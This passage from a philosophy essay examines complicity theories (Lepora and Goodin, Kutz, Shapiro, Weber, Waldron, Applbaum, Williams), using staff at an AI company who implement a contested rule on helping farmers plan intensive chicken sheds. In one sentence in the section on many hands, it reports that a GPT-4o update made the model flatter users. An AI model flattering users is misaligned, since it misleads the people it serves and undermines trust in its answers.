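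Lepora and Goodin think it more accurate to record both the good and the bad in treating people in such a camp than to say that a nurse with good intentions does nothing wrong. This is also useful in practice, because an agency that counts its contribution to the militias as bad has a reason to look for ways to reduce it. Their description applies to many more cases than Walzer's idea of dirty hands, because the contribution is bad even when the good at stake is small or a clean alternative exists.

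The last stage is to compare how much bad the complicit act does with how bad the alternatives would be. Blame is measured separately, so the policy writer can't subtract her blame score of 2.16 from a benefit to chickens. She would have to estimate how many birds are worse off because she drafted the rule and how many are better off because she kept part of it from being dropped. If drafting turns out better than the alternatives, it was the right choice, but her blame score is still 2.16, which many people will find odd.

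Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, make better sense of it by treating this kind of blame as a demand for a response. In their example, a commercial fertility clinic advertises "add-ons", extra treatments with little evidence behind them, and its board urges doctors to use them routinely. A doctor who offers them is complicit, but whether the doctor is to blame overall depends on how he or she responds. The doctor might challenge the policy or cut down on add-ons, or at least acknowledge the problem openly, justify staying and raise concerns. Stanbury and colleagues don't require anyone to risk their livelihood.

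AI staff also work for commercial companies, so the comparison is close. But the comparison departs from the formula, which has no term for protest. A doctor who objects but keeps prescribing contributes just as much as before, and the objection doesn't help the patients unless it eventually changes something.

Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, is stricter. He agrees that an accomplice must contribute to the wrong, but holds that contributing in this way is always blameworthy. *An ethical defense of safer supply*, a paper on services for drug users, explains his distinction between enabling a harm, by supplying a key ingredient, and facilitating it, by making it more likely. Someone who sells a murderer a gun has enabled the murder even if the buyer could have found a gun elsewhere. The shed plan looks like a key ingredient, and the rater's labels make it somewhat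 more likely that a farmer will get such a plan.

Part of the disagreement is about words. According to a review of Mellema's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he treats "morally blameless complicity" as a contradiction. He would presumably have to say that the bank teller at gunpoint is no accomplice, whereas Lepora and Goodin call the teller complicit but blameless. The reviewer's more serious complaint is that Mellema largely sets aside justification and excuse, and so says little about undercover police officers and others who contribute to a wrong to prevent a worse one. Such people, like the policy writer, want to know beforehand whether contributing would be justified, and an assurance that others will excuse them afterwards doesn't answer that. On Mellema's terms the policy writer is either to blame or not an accomplice, and neither description fits someone who made the best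 choice available even though it did the chickens some harm.

### Doctors and torture

Lepora and Goodin's other long example is a doctor whose patient is being tortured. Treatment may keep the patient fit for more torture. They argue that the doctor should respect the patient's wish for treatment, even if that makes the doctor complicit.

Shue (2017), in *Complicity and torture*, accepts their general claim that complicity can be right if it can reasonably be expected to lessen the victims' suffering, but doubts that it applies to the psychological torture the CIA developed. Such torture aims to reduce prisoners to a compliant, childlike state, so a doctor can't take what they ask for as their own wish. The authorities would also prevent any one doctor from getting to know a prisoner, and even a doctor who did could not act independently, because the authorities control the setting so completely.

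In their reply, also called *On complicity and compromise* (2016), Lepora and Goodin concede that such a patient might fail the standard tests of capacity to decide. But they argue that a doctor who refused treatment on that ground would abandon the patient, and might reinforce the torturers' message that the prisoner is a helpless child, so refusal could also be a form of complicity. This is a strong answer about the patient's wishes, but it does not address Shue's last point, because a doctor with no freedom of action may have no good to set against the complicity.

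The same point applies to the AI company. Chickens can't express wishes about the rule, so the policy writer has to judge their interests for them, which is difficult but possible. But if her managers dictate every word, she can't claim that she stayed to soften the rule.

Calain (2017), in *Response to ‘On Complicity and Compromise’ by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin*, mostly supports Lepora and Goodin's view. He notes that their strict definition of complicity requires only a causal contribution and knowledge of it, not a shared purpose, and he finds this convincing, though perhaps controversial. He observes that humanitarian workers often have a distressing sense of complicity, and a definition that excluded reluctant contributors would not address their experience.

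### False precision

Slim finds the framework "a bit clunky", though useful, and remarks on Lepora and Goodin's fondness for formulas. They offer the framework as a heuristic for making decisions, so it would be unfair to demand exact measurements, but there are deeper reasons to doubt it.

One difficulty for this view is that contributions may not come in amounts. Sartorio challenges the assumption that they do in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, and Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) take up the same question in their five-author paper, *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*. Bernstein argues in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* that the leading theories of causation can't capture the differences in contribution that matter morally.

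Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs, in *Graded Causation and Moral Responsibility*, think that responsibility is proportionate to causal contribution. But they would measure a contribution by how close it comes to being sufficient for the outcome, whereas Lepora and Goodin's measure, centrality, is how often it is necessary. The two measures can give very different results. Each marksman's bullet was enough to kill the prisoner but none was needed, so each marksman contributed a great deal on the first measure and very little on the second.

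The way the factors combine is also open to question. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, questioned the assumption that an act's moral status is a sum of separate amounts, one from each relevant factor. Lepora and Goodin avoid this assumption in the first half of their formula, where the factors multiply, but then add shared purpose as a separate amount. Because badness does not appear in that second half, two people who fully share a wrongdoer's purpose get the same addition, even if one wrongdoer is planning a massacre and the other a petty theft.

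Multiplying has its own drawback, because it compounds uncertainty. Suppose the policy writer puts her responsibility between 0.7 and 1, the badness of the sheds between 3 and 9, and her contribution between 0.2 and 0.6. Her score could be anywhere from 0.42 to 5.4, and the engineer's 3.00 falls near the middle of that range. The rater still ranks below her, since even a responsibility of 0.7 and a contribution of 0.1 would give the rater only half her lowest score at any given level of badness. But this is clear without the formula, because she contributes more than the rater and is at least as responsible. The formula would be most useful for comparing the policy writer with the engineer, who contributes slightly more and shares some of the farmer's purpose but may not have known better. That ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of how much contribution a unit of shared purpose is worth.

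The separate questions are more useful than the total. A policy writer who asks how reversible her contribution is may notice that the company can change a sentence in an afternoon, while a farmer will use the shed for decades. She may then ask for a review of the rule before many farmers have built anything.

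## The view that joining in is enough

In the invented figures for the farming rule, the rater's contribution to the sheds was only 0.05. That may be fair to the rater, but if a company divides its work among enough people, everyone's contribution can be that small, and then hardly anyone bears much responsibility. Christopher Kutz tried to solve this problem in *Complicity: Ethics and Law for a Collective Age* (2000). In its fourth chapter, *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, he argues that the most important harms of modern life come from groups, and that individual members rarely make a difference to them. If people are responsible only for the effects they produce, no member is accountable for these harms, and since a group consists only of its members, nobody is accountable for them.

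### The bombing of Dresden

Kutz's main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in February 1945. Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account of a talk by Kutz, gives figures of 1,000 aircraft, 8,000 crew and about 35,000 civilian deaths, though a commission of historians later lowered the estimate of deaths to 25,000 at most. The firestorm drew the oxygen out of the air, suffocating people in their shelters. If 999 aircraft had flown, just as many people would have died. So each crew member could truthfully say that he made no difference to the outcome and had no control over it.

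By ordinary standards, either point would clear him. People commonly assume that a person is accountable for a harm only if something she did made a difference to it, and only if she could control whether it happened. Kutz rejects both assumptions for what people do in groups. Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, quotes the Complicity Principle that he proposes instead, which has two parts:

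- Basis: I am accountable for what other people do if I intentionally take part in their wrong, or in the harm they cause.
- Object: I am accountable for the wrong or harm that we do together, "independently of the actual difference I make".

A navigator on the Dresden raid is accountable because he meant to take part in it, and that intention is the basis of his accountability. The object, or what he is accountable for, is the whole firestorm rather than one eight-thousandth of it.

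Kutz calls the navigator's state of mind a participatory intention, an intention to do one's part in something a group does. In his example, one person buys the wine for a picnic and another buys the cheese. Only the first can say "I bought the wine", so she is the exclusive author of that purchase, but both can say "we had a picnic", so they are its inclusive authors. Because each went shopping for the sake of the picnic, Kutz thinks each one's will is present in what the other does.

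Levine thinks nobody should accuse individual crew members, such as the navigator, of homicide, but he also thinks they have a permanent moral connection to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa doesn't have. They owe regret, remembrance and self-scrutiny, and perhaps some active work for peace with Germany after the war. If one of them said he didn't care what happened because his aircraft didn't change the number of dead, we would think something was wrong with him. This seems right, whatever one thinks of the theory behind it.

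Dresden is less of a problem for Lepora and Goodin than it first appears, though. On another night half the aircraft might have turned back, so each crew's contribution was potentially essential, like the back-up assassin's, though very small. In *Causeless complicity*, Kutz (2007) moved some way towards their view. He still denies that an accomplice must have caused anything, but he requires that the accomplice's help could have had an effect. The main remaining disagreement is about what the navigator is responsible for, since Lepora and Goodin would hold him responsible for a tiny contribution and Kutz for the firestorm.

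### A thousand labels

Training a model is like the raid in this respect. Helen Nissenbaum pointed out that often nobody in a software company is responsible for every decision, and that scattered groups of engineers build separate parts that also depend on other people's software. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) extends her analysis to machine learning, where the fault behind a harm could lie at any stage of the work or at several stages together. After a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users, OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem.

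Labels are even harder to separate than engineers' changes, because engineers fit the reward model to all the labels at once. Suppose 1,000 raters compare the same two shed plans, and 950 prefer the plan without the welfare warning. The reward model fits these choices best if it scores that plan 2.944 points higher, since σ(2.944) is 0.95. If one of the 950 had declined to answer, the best-fitting gap would have been 2.943 points. That rater's label changes the gap slightly, so the rater is not quite in the navigator's position, but it is very unlikely that any farmer would ever get a different answer because of it.

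Almost everyone involved could therefore truthfully say that the assistant would be much the same without them, although together they made it what it is. Under Kutz's principle, having made little difference individually is not a defence.

### Whether a reluctant worker joins in

It is less obvious that the rater has a participatory intention. The rater would be delighted if nobody built another shed, and intends only to finish the day's comparisons.

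Kutz discusses two people in a similar position. One is an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe some of them go into land mines for sale in the Third World. Kutz thinks the engineer's constant dealings with the company are enough to make him complicit, even if he is sceptical about its aims. The other is Miriam, who has pacifist leanings and works in a university laboratory on technology that the Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. When Miriam says "I only work in the lab", Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, and that the best explanation of her disclaimer is that she already accepts she is involved.

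That last step is weak, because people deny being involved in things for many reasons, including that they aren't involved. Pauer-Studer makes the related complaint that Kutz relies on what a person can manage to believe about herself. Some people easily believe a comfortable description of their job while doing something that contradicts it.

Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, challenges Kutz more directly. In his example, Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do as he says. He tells Baker to scrape the old paint off his house and Charlie to put on a new coat. Halfway through, Charlie announces that he is quitting, and Baker replies that it doesn't matter to him, since he will be paid regardless. If Baker had intended that the two of them paint the house, he would have taken over the painting, told Abel, or tried to persuade Charlie to stay. He does nothing, so evidently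 he intended only to scrape. Yet if Charlie changes his mind and finishes, the two of them will have intentionally painted the house together. Shapiro concludes that people can act together without participatory intentions, and that Kutz's theory requires too much commitment from them.

According to Shapiro, a shared plan unites alienated workers like these. Abel designed the plan so that Baker and Charlie would paint the house by following it. Both men accept it, which means that each does his own part and lets the other do his. They don't need to know the whole plan, as long as they could find out about the parts that concern them. Shapiro thinks large organisations nearly always depend on workers like this, such as a programmer who helps build an operating system but doesn't care whether it succeeds, because he gets paid either way.

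Shapiro grants in a footnote, however, that Baker and Charlie contribute to the painting intentionally, because they know that following the plan will have that result. Kutz's principle requires only that a person takes part intentionally. If knowingly fitting one's work to the plan is enough for that, the principle can survive without the participatory intention that was supposed to explain it. It does seem to be enough for some accountability, both for Baker, who helped get the house painted even if he never cared about it, and for the rater, whose work is like Baker's scraping.

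Pauer-Studer reaches a similar conclusion by asking whether a person's description of her work makes sense, given the rules that define it. A basketball player can break a rule now and then and still be a basketball player, but he can't reject the rules that define the game. In her main example, which is much graver, Pauer-Studer argues that Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS, could not coherently see himself as an uninvolved professional, because his role depended on the principles of the organisation he served. The rater's equivalent of "I only work in the lab" would be "I only judge which answer is better". But the plan without the warning is better only because the guidelines count it as better, so the rater can't explain the judgement without referring to the rule.

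Salomone-Sehr (2023), in *How to be minimalist about shared agency*, goes further than Shapiro and allows that people can share in an activity without knowing it. They need only conform to a common plan that helps to explain why they all conform. In one of his examples, a woman does most of the housework and so carries out her part of a plan in which her husband gets to have a career. She may feel complicit, and Salomone-Sehr leaves open whether she would be right. It would be harsh to call her complicit, especially if she had never noticed the plan. Acting together in this thin sense can't be enough to make someone accountable. The person must also know what she is part of, or be at fault for not knowing.

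Shapiro's argument also helps distinguish the rater from the policy writer. He thinks that when the participants are the main designers of a plan, they must intend the joint result, because otherwise nothing would motivate them to finish designing it. If the assistant kept adding welfare warnings despite the rule, the policy writer would be expected to find out why and write a clearer example. Her job is to bring about the result, even if she hates it. A rater who heard the same news could shrug, as Baker did.

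### Cleaners and customers

If knowingly taking part is enough to make someone complicit, then many people are complicit, including the cleaners, who know which company they work for, and the customers, who pay for its work. In a later chapter, *Problematic Accountability*, Kutz includes employment and contract among the common pursuits his account covers. Levine extends the idea to shareholders. He thinks that someone who chooses to buy stock in a company whose negligence kills people has a moral problem, even if she had no reason to know about the negligence.

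Kutz sets a limit on the principle. Individual polluters can together do terrible damage, but they are not intentionally taking part in a collective act of pollution, so the usual basis for the principle is missing. Most customers seem to fall outside the principle for the same reason, since someone who subscribes to the assistant to plan dinners does not share a goal involving chicken sheds with anyone.

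However, this limit may not hold once knowledge replaces intention as the criterion, because drivers know what comes out of an exhaust pipe. They are still excluded because nobody designed their driving as part of anything. A similar test excludes the cleaners. If the company dropped the farming rule, they would clean the same floors in the same way, whereas the rater would have to mark different answers as better. This test is stricter than Kutz's own view and might well clear his engineer, whose modules also go into ordinary consumer products.

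Kutz himself relies more on differences in what people owe. In *Complicitous Accountability*, he argues that anyone who intentionally participates is accountable in some form, but the form depends on that person's relationship to the victims and to onlookers. A survivor of Dresden could demand an explanation from the navigator, for instance, while another navigator could hardly reproach him. Kutz also holds the land-mine company's vice-president for sales more accountable than its engineer, because her job requires her to aim at selling mines. A cleaner at the AI company might owe only an honest admission of where she works.

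This answers part of the objection, because it is not absurd to say that nearly everyone at a company has something to answer for, if most of them have very little. But Kutz makes every participant accountable for everything the group did, so he needs another way to explain why some participants owe much more than others. It is true that this depends on the relationship, but saying so is not very informative.

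Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, offers a more definite scale. In his example, a villain asks criminals for money to hire an assassin and receives hundreds of small donations, far more than she needs. Any one donor's money might go unused. Bazargan-Forward thinks that every donor is still liable for the murder, because each authorised the villain to act on the donors' behalf. Authorisation comes in degrees, and it is stronger when both sides think of one as acting for the other, when more is at stake, and when the agreement is firmer. A signed contract, for example, creates a stronger relation than a wink.

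Applied to an AI company, this view is more lenient towards the rater than Kutz's. The company hired the rater to act for it, and the rater hasn't authorised the company to do anything. This sort of liability therefore seems to fall on the managers who approved the farming rule, and perhaps on a policy writer who agreed to it in the meetings. The rater would then answer only for what the labels themselves cause, which is probably closer than Kutz's verdict to what most people would say about a contractor on an hourly rate.

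### What the rater has joined

Suppose that helping with intensive farming is wrong. The rater has joined the company's project of building an assistant that will plan such sheds, but hasn't joined the farmer in anything, since the two have no common plan. The rater is therefore an inclusive author of the company's help. Kutz has a separate category, facilitation, for aiding a wrong without intentionally promoting it, and this describes the company's relation to the farmer fairly well. The central wrong here is the company's, whereas the contribution-based view most naturally started from the farmer's.

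The number of labels matters much less on this view. A rater who compared ten pairs of shed plans has joined in the same thing as one who compared ten thousand, though by Lepora and Goodin's formula the second has contributed far more. The exception is labels that can't affect any shed, such as practice comparisons that the company gives new raters and will never use in training. By Kutz's 2007 standard, marking those isn't complicity.

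The two views also give the rater different reasons to act. Someone with a blame score of 0.15 may reasonably conclude that the rule is other people's responsibility. Kutz wanted to give people in this position a reason to make up for the past and do better in future, and his theory does so. A rater who accepts it can't dismiss the matter by saying that one label in a thousand changes nothing, or that a colleague would have marked the same answer.

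Contribution is still the better guide for comparing the rater with the policy writer. The two views can be used together because, as Levine explains, Kutz regards responsibility for complicity as additional to what a person owes for harm she directly causes. The policy writer would then owe something for joining in, as the rater does, and something more for having written the approved example.

Inclusive authorship also covers the other half of the compromise. The same group taught the assistant to tell farmers who ask that the birds suffer, and why. A rater who never saw one of those answers can still say "we did that", in the same sense that the rater has to say it about the sheds.

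## The view that staff should carry out a fairly made decision

The company arrived at the farming rule by consulting the public and settling on a compromise. Many people would say that this gives the policy writer a reason to draft the rule, even if her drafting doesn't help the chickens. On the views described so far, how the company decided hardly matters, because her hands would be as dirty, and her contribution as large, if one executive had made up the rule alone.

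### The official who argued and lost

Max Weber held civil servants and political leaders to different standards. In *Politics as Vocation*, a lecture published in 1919, he says that when superiors insist on an order despite an official's protests, the official's honour lies in carrying it out "exactly as if the order agreed with his own conviction". Weber thought the machinery of government would fall apart without this self-denial. A political leader, by contrast, has to take personal responsibility for his actions and can't pass it on to anyone else.

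Weber held this ideal even though he thought the trained officials in a Prussian ministry understood its technical problems far better than the minister did. A policy writer who followed his advice would explain in meetings why she thinks the rule assists cruelty and, after losing, would write it as clearly as if she had proposed it. She and her opponents could then trust each other to draft rules they had argued against.

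Weber also compares the state with a private firm, whose shareholders have as little influence over its management as a people ruled by officials has over its government. But he was comparing who holds power, and didn't say that a clerk owes a board of directors what an official owes the state. His ideal also needs a leader who answers for the decision, as a minister may lose office over a bad law. If nobody at the company has to answer for the farming rule, a writer who sets aside her own judgment leaves nobody responsible for it.

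### Thinking that both policies ought to be enacted

It seems odd to carry out faithfully what one believes is wrong. Richard Wollheim described a similar oddity in voters in 1962. González-Ricoy, in *Democratic Legitimacy and the Paradox of Persisting Opposition*, sets it out as four beliefs held by a citizen who has just lost a vote:

- Policy A ought to be enacted.
- The policy that the majority chooses ought to be enacted.
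- The majority has chosen policy B, which is incompatible with A.
- So policy B ought to be enacted.

She seems to contradict herself. She could avoid this by giving up her belief in A when she hears the result, but then she wanted A only if most people agreed. González-Ricoy compares such a voter to Mary, who distrusts her own judgment in restaurants and votes for whatever she expects her friends to order. This works only if some of the friends know what they want. The citizen could instead give up her belief in B and obey only to avoid trouble. But then she would impose A on everyone if she had the power, and it is doubtful that she is a democrat.

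González-Ricoy's own solution is that she is answering two questions. A is her answer to what ought to be done, and B is her answer to what ought to be done if people are to follow a common authority. He suggests that some Egyptians who protested against the 2013 military coup may have thought this way. They could oppose President Morsi's policies and still want him to govern because he had won the election.

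The policy writer can therefore consistently believe that the assistant ought to refuse farmers and that she ought to draft a rule under which it helps them. But she still needs a reason to respect this particular way of deciding. Consistency alone doesn't provide one, since, as González-Ricoy observes, the same puzzle would arise for someone who thought that the Pope, a panel of experts or a lottery should decide.

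### Acting together in spite of disagreement

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron finds such a reason in what he calls the circumstances of politics. Latham-Gambi's *The Circumstances of Politics* explains that people feel a need for a common course of action but disagree about what it should be. Some disagreements can go on forever, and Waldron's *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006) gives the meaning of *Hamlet* as an example. When people disagree about rights, however, they often have to settle on something to act, although the settlement won't end the argument or prove the losers mistaken.

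Waldron objects to accepting a group's decisions with an exception for those that violate somebody's rights. People disagree about which decisions do that, so the exception would restart the argument that the decision was meant to settle. A policy writer who promises to draft every rule except the wrong ones creates the same problem. If the writer refused one half of the farming rule, and the engineer made the same promise and refused the other half, about answering questions on suffering, the company would have no rule for farmers.

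Waldron prefers majority voting because it gives each person's opinion the most weight it can have while giving everyone else's the same weight. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, quotes his view that giving votes equal weight is "a way of respecting persons". Someone who loses the vote but finds a way to get what she wanted anyway treats her own opinion as worth more than other people's.

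An AI company needs some common decision, since the assistant has to respond somehow when a farmer asks for a shed plan, and refusing is also a policy. But the company needs to agree on less than a legislature does. Where a rule is only a default, an animal charity and a poultry business can each have the version they prefer, whereas a law on how much space a hen must have applies to both.

### How sure the objector should be

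The policy writer might also be mistaken. Her colleagues heard the same evidence about chickens, and we can suppose they are about as thoughtful as she is. If they reached the opposite conclusion, someone has made an error, and she can't conclude that it was her colleagues just because she disagrees with them.

Waldron mentions a theorem published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785 that makes this more precise. If voters are right more than half the time on average, a majority of them is right more often than the average voter is, and larger groups do better. For example, if eleven people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. Now suppose that the eleven have voted seven to four for the farming rule, and that the policy writer is one of the four. If neither answer was more likely to begin with, the odds that the majority is right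 are

(0.6 / 0.4)^(7 − 4) = 3.375 to 1

which is a probability of about 77%. On these assumptions she should give her own view only a 23% chance of being correct.

But this result depends heavily on the assumptions. If five of the seven followed their director, there are only two independent judgments for the rule and four against it. The odds are then 2.25 to 1 that her side is right, a probability of about 69%. Her colleagues also share an employer who would like farmers as customers. This could make them right less than half the time, in which case a majority vote would be less reliable than one person's judgment. Nobody can check how often people are right about moral questions the way they can check a weather forecaster's record.

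If her confidence that the rule was wrong dropped to 23%, she would no longer have an objection to overcome. More plausibly, she goes from nearly certain to fairly confident. Even a low probability of doing wrong can be a serious reason to hesitate when the possible wrong is very large. If the chickens don't matter, a farmer spends a few seconds reading an unnecessary warning, but if they do, an assistant that omits the warning is helping to mistreat thousands of them. So she should take her colleagues' disagreement seriously, but it doesn't follow that she should do what most of them prefer.

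### Acting against a mistaken conscience

On a much older view, nobody should do what they believe is wrong, even if they are mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Conscience* traces the background of this view to St Paul, for whom the moral law is the objective standard and conscience could be called the subjective one. Some medieval thinkers held that a mistaken conscience binds people only in trivial matters, such as whether to pick up a leaf. Aquinas disagreed in *Summa Theologiae 1-2, q. 19, aa. 5-6*. He thought that anyone who chooses an act they believe is bad chooses badly, whether or not the act is actually bad. He applied this even to belief in Christ, which he considered necessary for salvation. Someone who reasoned that it was evil would do wrong to choose it.

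Following a mistaken conscience isn't always innocent either. Aquinas excuses a man who sleeps with a woman he mistakes for his wife, but not a man who thinks he has a duty to commit adultery, because the second man should have known better. Wu (2022), in *Aquinas on Wrong Judgments of Conscience*, describes the resulting dilemma, in which it seems equally wrong to ignore a mistaken conscience and to obey it. Aquinas answers that a person who is at fault for the mistake can give up the mistaken belief.

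If the policy writer is convinced that drafting the rule would be wrong, then on this view she does wrong by drafting it, even if her colleagues are right about chickens. The engineer's conscience binds in the same way, although the engineer's complaint is much slighter. But Aquinas understood conscience as applying what one knows to a particular act, and "the rule is wrong" is a judgment about the rule, not about drafting it. Before she concludes that she would do wrong by drafting it, she should consider how the company decided, what she agreed to in the meetings, and how likely she is to be mistaken. She may well decide that she can draft a rule she would have voted against, in which case drafting it doesn't go against her conscience. If she still thinks that drafting would be wrong, reminding her that the procedure was fair won't help, because she has already taken that into account.

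### The executioner of Paris

A person can also be too comfortable with what her role allows. Louis XVI appointed Charles-Henri Sanson as executioner of Paris. When the Revolution came, Sanson executed the king, and then members of one political faction after another as each lost power. In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) constructs the best defence he can for Sanson and finds it strikingly similar to what lawyers, officials and business executives say about their own work.

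Applbaum had already written about the case in *Professional Detachment* (1995), where Sanson argues with a critic named Mercier. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 26*, a set of teaching notes on the essay, Sanson says that the tribunal passes judgment and he carries it out, and that letting his own opinions interfere would replace the rule of law with arbitrariness. He argues that if he refused to execute people he thought innocent, every execution he performed would express his personal verdict, and he would be an assassin. Mercier replies that the law may require executions but doesn't require anyone to become an executioner. He is asking Sanson to refuse some executions, not to carry out any extra ones.

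Mercier's argument seems stronger. A rater who declined to compare shed plans would only be treating the day's other comparisons as tolerable, not endorsing them all. His point about the law applies to the company too. The law in many countries permits intensive farming, but it doesn't require an AI company to plan the sheds, or any particular person to write the rule.

Applbaum concludes that institutions and their roles "ordinarily cannot mint moral permissions". If a task would otherwise wrong someone, assigning it to a role doesn't normally make it permissible. He imagines a country called Badland, where everyone selfishly cheats and poisons everyone else. In neighbouring Roland, people appoint trustees to look after their interests, and the trustees take pride in their devotion to duty while doing the same things to the same victims, who are no better off. The trustees can't defend themselves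 by saying that they promised, since a promise to wrong somebody has no moral force. Renaming an act doesn't justify it either. A lawyer who deliberately makes people believe something false is still deceiving them, even if the profession calls it zealous advocacy.

This is a serious problem for Weber's ideal. Applbaum argues that public servants have to judge whether a policy is just and whether the people who ordered it had legitimate authority, and that these judgments will sometimes justify disobedience. But he doesn't want officials to do whatever they can get away with. He also allows that fair play can sometimes justify otherwise wrongful treatment of someone who willingly benefits from a shared scheme with the same rules for everyone. That might cover a business that loses out to a competitor, but it can't cover the chickens, which get nothing from the scheme and never chose to join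 it.

Applbaum shows that a fair procedure doesn't cancel a wrong, but not that the decision staff are asked to carry out is wrong. Nobody doubts that beheading an innocent person is a serious harm, while many thoughtful people see nothing wrong with a shed plan.

### AI developers and their roles

*Excuses, excuses* (2025) applies Applbaum's work and the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's account of moral agency in the professions to AI developers. It argues that developers are central to the business of AI but unjustifiably marginal as moral agents. It compares what developers have told researchers with Thompson and Nissenbaum's work on the excuses people make when many hands contribute to a result. The developers saw themselves as responsible for more than their role, but they lacked a strong community to examine their choices, and their workplaces often made it hard to act on that sense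 of responsibility.

Tricia Griffin, one of the researchers behind the article, interviewed more than 40 developers for her doctorate. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, she says that legal responsibility should stay with companies or their chief executives, but that developers should have to account for their choices. She recalls one developer who had to balance fairness against safety and aimed for a compromise without understanding what the trade-off implied. Weber's official could not have behaved honourably in that position, because he is supposed to protest before he obeys, and he can't object to a decision he doesn't understand.

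Griffin also thinks developers' relationship with the public is inherently manipulative, because AI depends on surveillance and mass data gathering. If so, developers are closer to Applbaum's adversaries than they might suppose. The farming rule fits that description less well, because it manipulates neither the farmer nor the public, and its possible victims are birds.

### Whether a company can have a legislature's authority

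Waldron imagines a citizen who has lost the argument and asks about the people who decided, "Why them? Why not me?", and why the views of those who agreed with her didn't count for more. If a legislature decided, the answer is that she had an equal vote in choosing its members and that each member's vote counted equally. Waldron thinks the answer is far worse if the United States Supreme Court decided, even though an elected president nominates its judges and an elected Senate approves them.

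A company's managers have an even weaker case. They can say that the company owns the model, is legally responsible for it, and asked people for their views. But consulting people doesn't give them a vote, as OpenAI's 2025 consultation showed.

Waldron points out that a parent on a bus has the right to decide whether to discipline her child, even if another passenger would decide better. A company may have a similar right to decide what its assistant does because it owns the assistant, and that gives staff a reason not to override its decision. But the other passenger doesn't have to help with the punishment. Likewise, the company's right gives a rater a much stronger reason not to secretly overrule the decision than to carry it out. A rater who openly declines the task isn't deciding for anyone else, but one who deliberately mislabels answers is, and would have a worse answer than the managers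 to the question "Why you?"

Legislatures may also have less authority than Waldron supposes. David Estlund argues that if authority must be justifiable to every person, and reasonable people disagree about nearly everything, Waldron's view leads towards anarchism. Latham-Gambi thinks that focusing on disagreement obscures how fragile a shared political life is and how much support it needs. This fragility gives citizens some reason to put up with laws they dislike, but users of an assistant have no comparable reason to protect one company's consultation process.

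Staff still have more reason to carry out a company's decision if the company heard those affected, gave its reasons, can revise the decision, and protects basic rights. Consent is probably the wrong test, though the usual objection is that users, outsiders and animals never gave it. Few citizens ever consented to their legislature, and users can at least go elsewhere, unlike people who live next to a new shed. González-Ricoy limits his argument to decisions that affect only members of the political community, and says that its reasons may be outweighed when a decision affects people who have no say, such as children.

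### What the procedure can ask of each of them

Chickens can't take part in a consultation, but people can speak for them, as some participants did. The company could also pay someone to study the evidence and argue the birds' side in the meetings, much as adults are supposed to speak for children. Waldron accepts that people in an overcrowded lifeboat could fairly vote on a general rule, such as drawing straws, but not on which person to throw overboard. A vote on a general rule is surely fair partly because the rule might turn out badly for any of the voters. Even with an advocate for the birds, a vote on farming would lack that kind of fairness, because everyone who took part in the consultation knew they would never live in the shed.

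The company's reasons also matter. The policy writer has some reason to respect the rule if the company chose it because people disagree deeply about farming and it didn't want to impose one side's view on everyone. She has much less if the company chose it because a large feed supplier threatened to cancel its contract. She should also ask whether the company has set a date to review the rule and whether anyone will look at new evidence. A review two years away would come too late for many generations of birds, but it would give her a real chance to change what happens to later ones.

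Part of the disagreement is whether chickens have basic rights, so protecting basic rights can't settle it. The company can still protect what both sides accept. Hardly anyone on either side would want the assistant to plan a shed that breaks animal welfare laws, so the rule should exclude such plans.

The engineer has the best reason of the three to go along, since the long answers do farmers little harm and people who share the engineer's opinion could take part in the consultation. The weight the policy writer should give the procedure depends on whether she agreed to the compromise and how confident she still is that the sheds are cruel. The rater's position is different because nobody consulted the rater, a contractor who learns of the rule from the guidelines and, unlike Weber's official, has had no chance to protest first. The company could easily change that by sending raters the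 draft guidelines, with its reasons, before they take effect.

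## The view that some work betrays the person who does it

The rater in the farming example gave up meat twenty years ago. Even if the company decided on the farming rule fairly and the rater's labels have almost no effect on any farm, the work may still harm someone with that history. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that moral theories often leave out this kind of harm. He argued this in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), where J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, and Williams attacks it.

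### George and Jim

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that does research for chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but points out that if George refuses, the post will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the research faster. He admits this is partly why he wants George to take the post.

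Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America when he comes to a town square where soldiers are about to shoot twenty local people, picked at random, to discourage protests. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If he accepts, the other nineteen go free, but if he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim cannot overpower the soldiers, and the captives are begging him to accept.

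A utilitarian would tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot, and would think both answers obvious. Williams thought the answer was wrong for George. He thought it was probably right for Jim, but not obviously so.

### Negative responsibility

If only outcomes matter, it makes no difference whether Jim kills someone or lets Pedro do it. Williams called the resulting doctrine negative responsibility. It holds that people are just as responsible for what they allow or fail to prevent as for what they do. Jim knows that one person will die if he shoots and twenty will die if he doesn't, so under this doctrine he is responsible for the twenty deaths if he refuses.

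Williams could see the appeal of negative responsibility. Most people accept that a benefit doesn't matter more morally just because I am the one who gets it, and under negative responsibility the same is true of a harm I do myself.

But Williams thought the doctrine ignored Pedro's own aims. If Jim refused and the captain told him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying. Jim's refusal only gives the soldiers the opportunity to act on their own aims. Williams found it more revealing to look at how those aims affect Jim's decision. On the utilitarian view, they largely determine it, and a different captain would have given Jim a different duty.

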